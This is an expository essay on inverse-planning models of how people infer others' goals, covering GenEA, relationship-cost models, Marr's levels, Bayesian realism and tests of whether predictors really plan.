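The actors described so far have been dots, or close to it. A real person has two hands and a limited reach, and can knock things over. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) presents GenEA, a model that plans for an actor with a body. In block-building tasks, GenEA chooses an action, such as picking up a block with the left hand. It computes how the arm would move, with some random error in where the block ends up, then simulates how gravity affects all the blocks. It searches through sequences of these steps and gives higher probability to plans that use less kinetic energy.

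The physics matters because a good plan may use gravity to move some of the blocks. In one example, the actor pulls out a red block and the blocks resting on it drop into their target positions. A planner that ignores gravity would have the actor move them by hand.

In the first experiment, 60 people saw photographs of five coloured blocks. On some trials they saw which block or blocks the actor grabbed first, and judged which of two finished structures the actor was trying to build. On others they saw the finished structure and judged which of two first moves the actor had made. GenEA's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.88. In the second experiment, 60 people saw blocks before and after someone rearranged them, and judged whether the person had used one hand or two. The correlation there was 0.93. GenEA also partly predicted how long people took to answer in both experiments.

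The third experiment used obstacle courses instead of blocks, and 60 people rated how hard it would be to cross each row of platforms. GenEA planned the crossing and used the cost of its best plan as its difficulty estimate, which correlated with people's ratings at 0.91. Seven pairs of courses differed only in whether some platforms were wood or stone. Both people's ratings and GenEA's estimates were higher on average for the wooden versions, because light platforms topple more easily. A version of the model without the physics did not distinguish wood from stone.

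In all three experiments, GenEA matched people better than that reduced version, simple heuristics and GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. But the heuristics were weak baselines. For the number of hands, the rule was that moving one block takes one hand and moving more takes two, so it could not produce the intermediate ratings that people often gave. For goals, the rule favoured whichever structure left the blocks less distance to travel. GPT-5 is a better test of whether a system trained on huge amounts of text and images, with no explicit planner, gives the same answers as people. But it was no longer among the strongest models when the study appeared, so its result is little evidence of what newer ones can do.

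### Relationships as costs

Effort is not the only thing that makes an action costly. Two colleagues at a food truck might walk some distance to find a knife so that they don't have to bite from the same burrito, while a couple would probably not bother. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add this kind of cost to inverse planning. The cost of an action is its physical effort plus its discomfort:

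discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Risk measures how much the action exposes people to each other, I is the intimacy of their relationship from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. This γ is unrelated to the γ in M2.

Suppose that biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4 and that γ is 1. A couple with an intimacy of 0.9 would feel a discomfort of 0.4, and colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2 would feel 3.2. If the only alternative is to fetch a knife, at an effort of 1, the softmax rule with β = 1 gives the couple a probability of 0.65 of sharing bites and the colleagues 0.10. An observer who initially thinks both relationships are equally likely, and then sees two people share bites, should believe with probability 0.87 that they are a couple. If the nearest knife is much further away, at an effort of 4, that probability is only 0.59, because even colleagues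 might then prefer to share.

Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 participants, who read short stories and gave their opinions before and after learning what the two people did. Some participants knew the pair's relationship and inferred how much they wanted the food, while others did the reverse. In several experiments, participants also judged how difficult the safer option would have been. Two experiments replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a bed, using someone's hairbrush or talking about a painful breakup.

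People reasoned much as the model predicts. They took sharing as a sign of stronger desire when the relationship was formal, and they drew weaker conclusions about intimacy when hunger or a missing knife could explain the sharing. The model's predictions correlated with the average changes in opinion at between 0.987 and 0.991. That is close to the best possible result, since the averages from one half of the participants correlated with those from the other half at about 0.997.

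One rival model left out discomfort, so its predictions were nearly the same for every relationship. The other used only discomfort, which amounts to a direct rule that risky contact means intimacy. It correctly predicted the direction of people's judgments about relationships, but not how those judgments depended on desire and effort. This is evidence against a simple association, because people drew different conclusions from the same action in different circumstances.

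Two details of the method temper the result. After seeing where the original model went wrong, the researchers made an unplanned change, giving extra weight to some of the alternative actions for certain judgments. The correlations also use averages across 16 stories, which smooths out errors on individual ones. However, the researchers predicted each story from a model fitted to the other 15. When they applied the weights for desire, effort and discomfort from the food stories to the other stories, the correlation was still 0.977.

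This model involves very little planning. A language model, Llama 3.3, typically lists two to four other things the pair could have done and rates every option for risk, effort and how well it satisfies their desire. The inverse-planning part then compares only these few single actions, without searching through sequences of actions.

### What the experiments leave untested

Participants in most of these studies chose from a short list of explanations. The first two maze experiments offered three goals, and GenEA's goal trials offered two. Someone watching a stranger in the street has to come up with possible goals before weighing them. A model given a list skips this step, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would infer goals without one.

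The scenes were also short. The hunters moved three times, and the paths in the first two maze experiments lasted at most 16 steps, so an observer could feasibly plan for every possible goal. Longer scenes would show whether people keep doing this or start to take shortcuts.

A model can match people's average judgments without describing how any one person reasons. If observers give goal A an average probability of two thirds, everyone may be moderately confident in A, or two thirds of them may be certain of A while the rest are certain of B. In the hunters' prediction task, each participant had to pick a single move, so the probabilities compared with the model came entirely from differences between people.

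Many of the rival models also contained planners. M1, H, TrueBelief, NoCost and the level-K model all compute which actions serve a goal, but they differ from the winning models in what they assume about the actor or how much of the path they use. Their failures show which assumptions people make. The evidence against models with no planner comes from fewer comparisons, mainly with MotionHeuristic, the block heuristics, GPT-5 and the rule that contact means intimacy.

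Researchers have studied prediction of future actions much less than inference of goals. The first two maze experiments used 194 stimuli to ask about goals, while the third collected 32 average predictions, each a choice between two routes. GenEA's trials on first moves come close to prediction, but participants already knew what the actor had built. Only the study on hunters compared inference and open prediction using the same scenes, and the model's correlation with people dropped from 0.90 for inference to 0.74 for prediction. Some of that drop may come from asking for a single choice instead of a rating. The researchers also compared the model's predictions with those of participants, so a model could score perfectly by making the same mistakes as they did.

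## What counts as a planner inside a predictor

Two observers can make the same prediction in different ways. At the junction, once the actor has gone around the wall, an observer with the right costs expects it to go around again with probability 0.86. One observer might calculate this probability from a map of the maze, while another might read it from a table or remember what similar actors did. Whether observers contain planners depends on which of these methods count as planning.

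Definitions of planning differ mainly in when it happens. The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. This can happen long before anyone acts. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define planning more narrowly, as making a decision by mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Reinforcement-learning researchers distinguish decision-time planning, done when the agent has to choose, from background planning, which uses a model in advance to improve stored values. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) reports that the simplest versions of the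 two perform equally well, so one cannot tell from good performance which kind a system uses.

The dispute over predictors is about decision-time planning. A predictor contains a planner in this sense if it works out and compares the consequences of the actor's options while making the prediction. Planning for some other purpose does not count, as when a passer-by works out her own way home while watching a stranger.

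### Six predictors at one junction

Suppose six predictors all output 0.86. Someone then removes the piece of wall beyond the gap, and all six receive the new layout. The correct prediction is now 0.12.

| How the predictor gets its answer | Does it plan when it predicts? | Did planning happen earlier? | Prediction after the wall changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches afresh for the best route to each goal, with a dedicated planner | Yes | It need not have | 0.12 |
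| Runs its own planner with the actor's goal and costs | Yes | It need not have | 0.12 |
| Reads the costs from a distance table | Barely: it only compares stored costs | Yes, when someone built the table | 0.86 until someone rebuilds the table |
| Gives the answer directly, as a trained network | Not necessarily | Yes, if a planner supplied the training answers | Close to 0.12 or close to 0.86, depending on its training |
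| Follows a script: "this actor goes around 86% of the time" | No | It need not have | 0.86 |
| Looks up observed cases | No | Only in the actors it observed, if they planned | 0.86 if it falls back on the old maze, and correct only if it has cases from the new one |

The trained network is the hardest to classify. If it learned from this maze alone, nothing in its training links the new opening to a new route, and its answer will probably stay near 0.86. If it learned from a planner's answers in thousands of mazes, it may get close to 0.12 in one quick step. That would be amortised inference, because the planner did the planning when it produced the training answers. But training could instead have produced a network that plans internally each time it answers.

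Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They avoid the question by defining planning in terms of behaviour. This is reasonable if only a system's performance matters, but it can't establish what the system contains.

Some stored tables also cope with more changes than others. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, study one called the successor representation. For every square s, it stores M(s, s′), the time the agent can expect to spend in each square s′ from then on, with later visits counting for less. The value of a square is then a simple sum:

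V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

R(s′) is the reward in square s′. Because the table keeps rewards separate from movements, a new reward changes R and leaves M alone.

Russek and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In one, the agent explored a maze at random, then learned that one square held a reward, but only by starting there. An agent using the successor representation could immediately take the shortest path to the reward from the other end of the maze. An agent that stored only the total value of each square could not, even with a model that let it look one step ahead.

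In the other maze, a barrier appeared on the agent's usual path, and the agent learned about it by starting right beside it. This corrected the table's entries for that square. The entries for squares further back still reflected the open path, so the agent walked towards the barrier, while a full planner took the detour. The successor representation failed this test whatever its parameters. An observer that used such a table to predict someone else could therefore cope with a new goal but fail when a wall moved.

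### A route map, a thermostat and Block's machine

A route map with every distance worked out in advance is close to the borderline of what counts as a planner. For the mazes of 17 by 9 squares, a table of distances between all pairs of squares has at most 153 × 153 = 23,409 entries. To predict a move, the observer adds the length of each possible step to the stored distance from the next square to the goal, and compares the totals. This is one step of planning, and the rest was done when the table was computed.

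A program that rebuilds the table after every change, before it answers, plans at decision time. Russek and colleagues describe a compromise in which an agent updates its stored values between decisions by replaying past or simulated experience. Enough replay makes these values as good as a planner's, but the agent still relies on old values when it has too little time or the situation is truly new.

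A thermostat follows one rule, which is to switch on when the room is too cold, and it never compares what would happen under different actions. It still seems to pursue a goal, because it adapts to some changes. If someone opens a window, it keeps the heating on for longer. But if an electrician connects the same switch to an air conditioner, the thermostat will keep cooling a cold room. A planner with a correct model of the new wiring would leave the switch off.

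An observer can also work like a thermostat, by predicting that the actor will take whichever step most reduces its straight-line distance to the goal. This rule still works if the actor starts somewhere new or the goal moves. It fails when the actor has to move away from the goal to get around a wall, because the observer will predict that the actor keeps heading towards the goal.

Lookup tables pose a harder problem, because a large enough one would never fail. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that holds conversations by lookup. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle record every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It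 handles each later reply the same way. The machine always has a sensible response, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every line.

Block attributes the lookup machine's intelligence to its programmers because they thought of the very puns it makes. Engineers who give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems have not thought of its answers themselves, so he rejects the objection that his argument would credit every machine's intelligence to its builders. Similarly, someone who fills in a table of routes has to work them out first, but an engineer can write a search algorithm without working out the routes it will find.

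Block also compares his machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because a person at the other end hears the questions. The machine's programmers never hear the questions, and they finished their thinking before the conversation began. An observer who phoned a friend for each prediction would be like the radio, since the friend could plan on the spot, while one who used a complete table would be like Block's machine.

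*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right, Block's example is still useful, because planning at decision time is a kind of processing, whatever intelligence is.

For the mazes, a version of Block's machine would store a planner's prediction for every possible layout. It would pass any test that involved moving walls, because it would have an entry for the new layout. However, if each of the 153 squares can be open or blocked, there are about 10⁴⁶ layouts, far too many to store. Real predictors are much smaller. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 1.29 million parameters that solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. If a system of that size succeeds in a great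 many new layouts, it must be doing more than looking up answers, though it could be applying good rules of thumb instead of planning.

### Three claims about planning

Saying that a predictor plans may mean only that it behaves as if it does. Guez and colleagues look for three signs of such behavior: the system copes with new situations, learns from relatively little data, and performs better with more computing time. They chose signs that don't depend on how the system works inside.

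Another claim is that the predictor represents future steps and that these representations cause its output. Taufeeque and colleagues require that a simple statistical model can predict future actions from the network's internal state, and that changing that state changes the actions to match. Both conditions are necessary, because a network could contain information about future steps without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between representations that are compatible with planning and places in the network where a plan affects the text. When the system is predicting another agent, the represented steps must also be that agent's, so evidence that a system plans its own moves does not show that it plans the moves of an agent it is predicting.

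The remaining claim is that the predictor compares alternatives at the moment of prediction. Search is only one way of doing this. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. Value iteration would not clearly qualify, because it never lists whole routes, but it does compare the available actions in every square.

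*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that falls between the last two claims. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. An agent could meet this definition by repeatedly improving one plan, without comparing it with another. Bush and colleagues conclude that a box-pushing network plans, while Taufeeque and colleagues doubt that a network of the same design searches, and both could be right under their own definitions.

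Any of the three claims can be true without the others. A complete lookup table behaves as if it planned, but it doesn't represent future steps or compare options. Someone who has memorised directions to a friend's house represents the turns ahead and follows them without considering any other route. An observer with an outdated map may carefully compare the actor's options and still predict badly.

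### How to tell them apart

The most direct test is to change the environment and check the predictor's first answer, before it gets any feedback. Changes to goals and changes to walls need separate tests, because a successor representation can pass one and fail the other. If a predictor registers that a wall has moved but doesn't change its answer when it should, it is probably using stored results. Success is harder to interpret, particularly for a network that may have trained on similar mazes. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* similarly warns that apparent planning in animals may come from working memory or from repeating past actions.

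Extra computing time should help a planner that has not finished. After three rounds of value iteration, for example, the planner still has the wrong value for a square four steps from the goal, and a fourth round corrects it. A finished table gives the same answer however much time it has. Researchers can test a network by presenting the same position several times before letting it act. If its choices improve, the network is using the repeated computation, but it might only be refining a rough guess. The evidence for planning is stronger if the extra time helps most where planning is hardest.

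Researchers can measure how long people take to make a prediction. If an actor has two options at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and an observer who considers even a fraction of them should take longer than one who recalls an answer. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe brain recordings that show two speeds of mental simulation, a slow one at about 800 milliseconds per state and a fast one with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. Looking four steps further ahead would add about 3.2 seconds at the slow speed and 0.16 to 0.8 seconds at the fast one.

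Response times can hide planning or falsely suggest it. People also plan while resting between decisions, so a quick answer may draw on earlier planning. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes that in familiar environments the brain can evaluate many possible futures in parallel. If so, considering more routes need not take longer. An observer who uses a simple rule may also hesitate when two options look equally good. A fair test would vary how far ahead the observer has to look while holding constant how close the options are in value.

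If researchers can access a predictor's internal state, they can also edit the future steps it represents. Taufeeque and colleagues train a probe, a simple model that reads a planned direction from the network's activations. If h is the list of activations and p the list of the probe's weights, the probe's score for a direction is h · p, the sum of their products. To raise that score to at least α while changing the activations as little as possible, they use:

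h′ = h + max(0, α − h · p) × p / |p|²

If the score for "up" is 4 and α is 10, the edit raises the score by 6. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero, then check whether the network goes up. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to text by suppressing features that encode a later word. It counts the case as planning if that word disappears and the words leading up to it also change.

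Such edits can show that represented steps cause the output, but not that the predictor compared them with anything. Editing a cost is not enough either. If a researcher changes the cost of reaching A through the gap from 9 to 5, the prediction falls from 0.86 to 0.12 whether the predictor is a planner or a distance table. Editing the predictor's representation of the wall is more informative. If the predictor then changes the 9 to a 5 itself, it is working out costs from a model of the maze, which a stored table cannot do.

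## Whether a good fit shows that observers plan: Marr's levels

Researchers can edit the activations of a network, but not the thoughts of a person watching a maze. Most of the evidence about human observers consists of their judgments, and the usual case for a planner in the observer starts from how well inverse-planning models match them:

1. Inverse-planning models match people's judgments better than rival models do.
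2. These models use a planner to work out what to expect from the actor.
3. The model that best matches people's judgments describes how people arrive at them.
4. So people who interpret and predict others contain a planner.

The experiments support the claim about fit, although many of the rival models also contained planners and most of the others were simple heuristics. The models use planners by design, but those planners have little in common. Baker and colleagues ran value iteration on a grid, while Shah and colleagues searched through sequences of block moves and simulated gravity after each move.

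The weak premise is that the model that best matches people's judgments describes the mechanism behind them. Suppose someone replaces the planner in M2, the maze model in which goals can change, with tables of the costs it would have computed. The probabilities and the 0.97 correlation with people's judgments in the first maze experiment stay the same. The two models tie for the best match, but they can't both describe what people do, because one plans and the other looks up numbers. Participants are very unlikely to have memorised such tables, but the correlation gives no reason to rule them out.

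### Three levels of explanation

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr drew the distinction that this argument overlooks. Zednik and Jäkel (2016) describe his three levels of analysis in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*. At the computational level, researchers ask what a system does and why that is appropriate to its task. At the algorithmic level, they ask what steps the system uses to do it. At the implementational level, they ask where those steps happen in the brain or another physical structure.

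A navigation app illustrates all three levels. At the computational level, it turns a starting point, a destination and a road map into the quickest route, because drivers want to save time. At the algorithmic level, it might search with A*, run value iteration or add up travel times that its makers stored in advance. At the implementational level, the steps might run on a chip in the phone or on a distant server. A driver could check a thousand routes and find that each was the quickest without learning whether the app had searched for them.

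The driver would still have learned something about the app's algorithm, because an app that always chose the widest road would have failed the check. A computational-level result rules out every algorithm that gives the wrong answers, but it can't distinguish among those that give the right ones.

M2 is a computational-level description of an observer in the same sense. It specifies that the observer works out the probability of each goal given the path so far, for an actor that prefers efficient routes and sometimes changes its goal. It also gives a reason for working this out, since these probabilities are the best guess the evidence allows. Marr recommended starting at this level because an algorithm is easier to understand once one knows what problem it solves, but he held that a complete understanding requires all three levels.

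The levels are easy to confuse here. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, point out that Bayes' rule is both a mathematical statement of what someone should believe and a procedure for updating beliefs. Similarly, the equations of value iteration define the cost of reaching a goal from each square, and applying them repeatedly is one way to compute that cost. A modeller who writes them down may intend only the definition.

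### What the modellers claim

Baker and colleagues make claims of both kinds. They propose that the machinery of goal-directed action can also run in an inverse direction, which is a claim about mechanism, and their abstract describes the results as evidence for an "approximately rational inference mechanism". In their conclusion, however, they place the work in the tradition of ideal observers, which are models of the best possible performance on a task. Vision researchers use these models to measure how close people come to that limit, which doesn't require knowing how people do the task.

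Baker and colleagues also compare inverse planning to the idea of vision as inverse graphics. A graphics program turns a description of a scene into an image, and a viewer has to recover the scene from the image. A viewer could do this without rendering an image, if experience had taught the visual system which scenes usually produce which images. An observer could likewise infer goals from actions without planning. The mechanism that Baker and colleagues propose may well exist, but their correlations do not test whether observers use it.

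Shah and colleagues are more explicit: they call GenEA, their model of actors with bodies, a computational-level account and allow that the mind may approximate its probabilities with a collection of smaller models and modules. This restriction is sensible because much of GenEA is engineering. In the obstacle courses, the actor's body is the lower half of a humanoid robot called Talos, and in the block tasks a program computes each arm movement over 200 time steps. A good match with human ratings is no reason to think that people imagine a robot's lower body or compute arm movements this way.

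They make one stronger claim, that any representation people use must be broadly analogous to GenEA's, with its separate levels for actions, movements and physics. Their comparisons support part of this. A version of GenEA without physics matched people's judgments less well, so those judgments must somehow account for how blocks fall. But a network trained on GenEA's answers would also account for this, and might have no separate levels.

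### The dispute over Bayesian models

Inverse planning is one of many Bayesian models in psychology, and researchers have argued for years about what such models explain. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, object that much of this work tries to explain behaviour from rational principles without reference to psychological or neural processes. They call this attitude Bayesian Fundamentalism and compare it to behaviourism, which also set aside what happens inside the head. They also argue that modellers often fail to separate their psychological claims from details of the software and rarely compare several Bayesian models of the same task.

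In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and loss functions in so many ways that the models become unfalsifiable. An example from Zednik and Jäkel shows how this can happen. People see bars of different lengths and sort them into two equally common categories. The bars average 10 centimetres in category A and 12 in category B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The best policy is to answer A for any bar shorter than 11 centimetres.

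Suppose someone's cut-off is 11.3 centimetres instead. A bar of that length is exp(0.6) ≈ 1.8 times as likely to come from B as from A. This cut-off is optimal if the person believes about 65% of the bars belong to A. It is also optimal if they believe the categories are equally common but consider it 1.8 times as bad to mistake an A for a B as the reverse. Zednik and Jäkel add that a left-handed person may find the button for A easier to press. A modeller who can choose among these explanations after seeing the data can make almost any cut-off look rational.

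This criticism applies to some of the inverse-planning results. M2 matched people's judgments in the second maze experiment only when the actor was modelled as much more erratic than in the first. Other results depend less on such modelling choices. M3, the model with subgoals, correlated very highly with people's predictions for any β of 2 or more and any κ up to 0.95. GenEA matched people better than its rivals whether the cost of a plan was its kinetic energy, its number of actions or a cost taken from the software that computes the movements. Baker and colleagues also compared four models of the same task, as Jones and Love recommend. The close match is therefore probably not just the result of flexible parameters, but that does not make it evidence about the algorithmic level.

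Griffiths and colleagues reply that the critics have misunderstood what the models are for. They see a Bayesian model as a hypothesis about the problem people are solving. In their view, a close match does not imply that people compute the optimal solution, which would take far too much computation in most realistic tasks. They borrow an analogy from Marr, in which aerodynamics helps to explain how birds fly by specifying what bone and muscle must achieve, but not how they achieve it.

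They also describe a mechanism that gives Bayesian answers without doing Bayesian calculations. In an exemplar model, people store past events in memory and recall them according to their similarity to the present one. The stored events serve as the prior and similarity serves as the likelihood, although the algorithm has no explicit representation of either a prior or a likelihood.

The same can happen with a planner. At the junction in the earlier example, suppose an observer remembers 100 journeys, half of which ended at goal A and half at goal B. If the actors followed the softmax rule with β = 1, about 44 of the 50 heading for A went around the wall, and so did about one of the 50 heading for B. The observer now sees someone go around, recalls the 45 similar journeys and notices that 44 of them ended at A. This gives A a probability of 0.98, the same answer as inverse planning, though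 the observer has neither planned nor applied Bayes' rule. However, this method needs many memories of the same junction, and participants in the maze experiments had never seen the mazes before.

Bowers and Davis answer that, whatever researchers say about levels, in practice they treat a successful Bayesian model as evidence that people are close to optimal. They have a point about how people read such results, but this is a mistake about optimality, and it would take a further inference to conclude that the observer plans. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, deny that anyone holds the view Jones and Love attack, and say that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms and their implementation in the brain. Some Bayesian researchers do make claims about mechanism. For example, Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*,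 proposes that Bayesian inference is one mechanism by which children learn causal models of the world.

Griffiths and colleagues remark in a footnote that a correct account of a mechanism should match behaviour better than a correct account of its function, because real mechanisms have limitations that cause errors. If so, people's departures from an inverse-planning model are better evidence of how they think than their agreement with it.

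### Realists and instrumentalists

Philosophers have debated whether a successful Bayesian model gives any reason to believe in the processes it describes. Instrumentalists regard such models as tools for predicting and summarising behaviour. Zednik and Jäkel think this is a fair view of a computational-level model taken alone, but they doubt that a mere tool explains anything. They quote David Danks, who argues that showing behaviour to be optimal does not establish why it occurs, since people might act optimally by historical accident or because they have no other options. Zednik and Jäkel think modellers should start from the computational level and use it to form testable hypotheses about the other two levels. They admit that this involves much guesswork and that different researchers may reach conflicting explanations.

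Realists hold that a model's success can be a reason to think it is approximately true. Rescorla (2025), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, defends this view against Ned Block. Block describes an experiment in which pea plants had their roots divided between two pots with the same average nutrient level, which was constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. Decision theory would recommend the same pattern, avoiding risk when nutrients are plentiful and taking it when they are scarce. But a plant has no nervous system with which to represent probabilities, and Block suggests that evolution may have given human perception similar shortcuts.

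Rescorla accepts that a lookup table or a system trained by rewards could imitate Bayesian inference. But he argues that nobody has a detailed Bayesian model of the pea plant, with priors and precise predictions, whereas Bayesian models explain many different findings about human perception. He thinks the possibility of imitation deserves serious attention only once someone develops it into a rival model that explains as much.

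He also argues from the way people adapt. In one experiment, people's estimates of distances in a virtual environment drifted towards the average of the distances they had encountered there. Realists can explain this by a prior that changes to match recent experience. Training by rewards would not explain it, because participants got no feedback on their performance apart from a few practice trials. Block answers that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. That is possible, but it explains very little until someone describes how it works.

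Others doubt that the Bayesian models deserve this trust. *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* argues that the Bayesian approach is no simpler or more unifying than its alternatives. Williams and Drayson argue that the debate conflates two questions: whether a model describes only inputs and outputs or also the mechanism between them, and whether to take that description literally. On their view, someone could believe that observers really compute M2's probabilities without having an opinion about how.

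Even if observers really do use Bayesian inference, it does not follow that they plan. An inverse-planning model combines the two processes, but an observer could use either without the other. An observer could compare possible goals by Bayes' rule without planning, using costs recalled from memory. Another could do without Bayesian inference and plan a route to one likely goal, check whether the actor is following it, and consider a different goal only if the actor is not.

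Rescorla's argument about changing priors applies mainly to the weighing of goals. In the third maze experiment, for example, participants came to expect a detour after seeing an alien take several, much as if they were updating their beliefs about its goals. An equivalent argument for a planner would start from changes in the environment. In mazes they had never seen before, people interpreted the same movement differently depending on whether the wall had a gap. A planner easily explains this, which by Rescorla's standard counts in its favour unless someone offers a detailed model that handles new walls equally well without a planner. The simple heuristics in these studies do not handle new walls that well, but a trained network might.

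### Evidence from response times

To move from the computational level to the algorithmic level, researchers need measurements that depend on how people reach an answer as well as on the answer itself. Shah and colleagues used one such measurement, response time, which they recorded in the two block-building experiments without telling participants.

They interpreted the times using the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions between two options. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option, and the faster it builds up on average, the sooner the person decides. For each option, Shah and colleagues added up the probabilities of all GenEA's plans consistent with it, and they used the difference between the two totals as a stand-in for this rate. If the totals are 0.7 and 0.1, the difference is 0.6. If they are 0.45 and 0.35, the difference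 is 0.1, and without noise the decision would take six times as long.

People did answer faster when the difference was larger. The correlation with response time was −0.54 for judgments about goals and first moves, and −0.59 for judgments about whether the person had used one hand or two. The difference therefore accounts for about 29% and 35% of the variation in response time between trials, which is quite a lot given that participants had no time limit and answered by moving a slider. There were only 17 distinct trials in the first experiment and 22 in the second, so these figures are uncertain.

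In both experiments, GenEA's difference explained significantly more of the variation in response times than participants' own ratings did. The ratings are a measure of difficulty, because a rating near the middle of the scale suggests an uncertain choice. The comparison therefore addresses the worry that people are slow whenever they find a choice difficult, and that any measure of difficulty would predict this. It suggests that observers have some internal quantity that rises and falls with GenEA's difference and only partly shows in their ratings.

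Shah and colleagues conclude that GenEA captures important aspects of the underlying cognitive process. That is reasonable for the final comparison between the options, but the response times do not show how people arrive at the two totals they compare. GenEA finishes planning before it calculates the difference between the totals, so an observer who recalled them from memory, or got them in one quick step as a trained network might, would hesitate on the same trials. The response times also do not always distinguish between planners. In the experiment about hands, the version of GenEA without physics predicted them about as well as the full version did, though it matched people's judgments less closely.

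The time that planning takes would be more informative. GenEA's planner uses breadth-first search, trying every permitted action from the starting arrangement, then every permitted action from each of the results, until it has nothing left to explore. An observer who searches this way should be slower on trials with more arrangements to explore, even when the difference between the totals is the same. The lack of a slowdown would count against this kind of search, but it would not rule out planning, because people could search more selectively than GenEA does.

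### Other ways to observe the process

Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how people plan their own routes through a maze, then using those measurements in place of the ideal planner to predict how the same people interpret others. If someone habitually overlooks a certain kind of shortcut and also fails to expect others to take it, a planner used for both tasks would explain the match, but a table of correct distances would not. Not knowing about the shortcut could also produce the match, so researchers would have to check that the person knows it exists.

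Eye movements could show which options an observer considers before answering. Unlike someone who judges only by the actor's latest move, someone comparing routes has a reason to look at a gap that the actor passed by. Since a gap may also attract attention because it stands out, a fair test would compare how often observers look at a gap that leads to one of the goals and an equally visible one that leads to a dead end.

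A memory task, such as remembering a string of digits while watching the actor, would interfere with planning if the observer has to keep partial routes in mind, but it would also make the actor's moves harder to remember. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the actor's path the same length and varying how many steps remain to each goal. If the task impairs the observer's performance more when the goals are further away, the observer is probably working through the steps to each goal.

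Testing observers under time pressure could show what they do when they cannot finish planning. In some mazes from the first experiment, people favoured goal A because the actor had ignored the gap that led to B. If hurried observers rated the two goals about equally, they would be relying on the actor's latest move and would need more time to consider the route the actor had not taken. If they still favoured A, but less strongly, they might have compared the routes only roughly.

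## Observers who plan only partly or by sampling

People may compare routes only roughly even without time pressure, because exact inverse planning quickly requires a lot of computation. The observer has to plan for every goal the actor might have and, if the actor replans as it goes, update those plans at every step. With G goals, T steps and B units of search per plan, the total is G × T × B units. For ten steps and 100 units per plan, three goals require 3,000 units of search and 800 goals require 800,000.

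### When goal inference is tractable

The number of possible goal combinations grows exponentially with the number of goals an actor has. If each goal could be any of four things, three goals have 4³ = 64 possible combinations, and twenty have about a trillion. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, studied when an observer can avoid working through so many combinations. They proved that Bayesian inverse planning is intractable in general, which means that with every known method, computing time grows exponentially in the hardest cases. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, illustrate the effect with an input of size 50. A method that takes n² steps finishes in 25 milliseconds, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps at the same speed needs more than 350 years.

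Blokpoel and colleagues also worked out which restrictions help:

| What the observer can rely on | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Few observed actions, few available actions, few goals at once | No |
| Few observed actions, few available actions, few possibilities for each goal | No |
| Few goals at once, few possibilities for each goal | Yes |
| One explanation much more probable than the rest, few possibilities for each goal | Yes |

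Both tractable cases require few possibilities for each goal. Zeppi and Blokpoel apply this requirement to the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's proposal that imitation, teaching and social norms make people similar enough to interpret easily. Norms could make behaviour less ambiguous or lead people to pursue fewer goals at once. But a community could share an enormous set of possible goals, and Zeppi and Blokpoel know of no cultural process that keeps this set small. They also warn that accepting an approximate answer does not guarantee that the problem becomes tractable.

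These proofs concern the hardest cases, so an observer could still do exact inference in a maze with three goals. In everyday life, something has to narrow down the possible goals before the observer plans for them.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

An inverse-planning model can limit the actor's computation or the observer's. The observer may assume that the actor plans only a few steps ahead, as when someone expects a friend to leave home without their keys. The observer may also simplify its own calculations, for example by considering only two goals. These limits are independent, so a powerful computer could work out everything a forgetful actor might do, and a hurried observer could check two goals while assuming that the actor plans perfectly.

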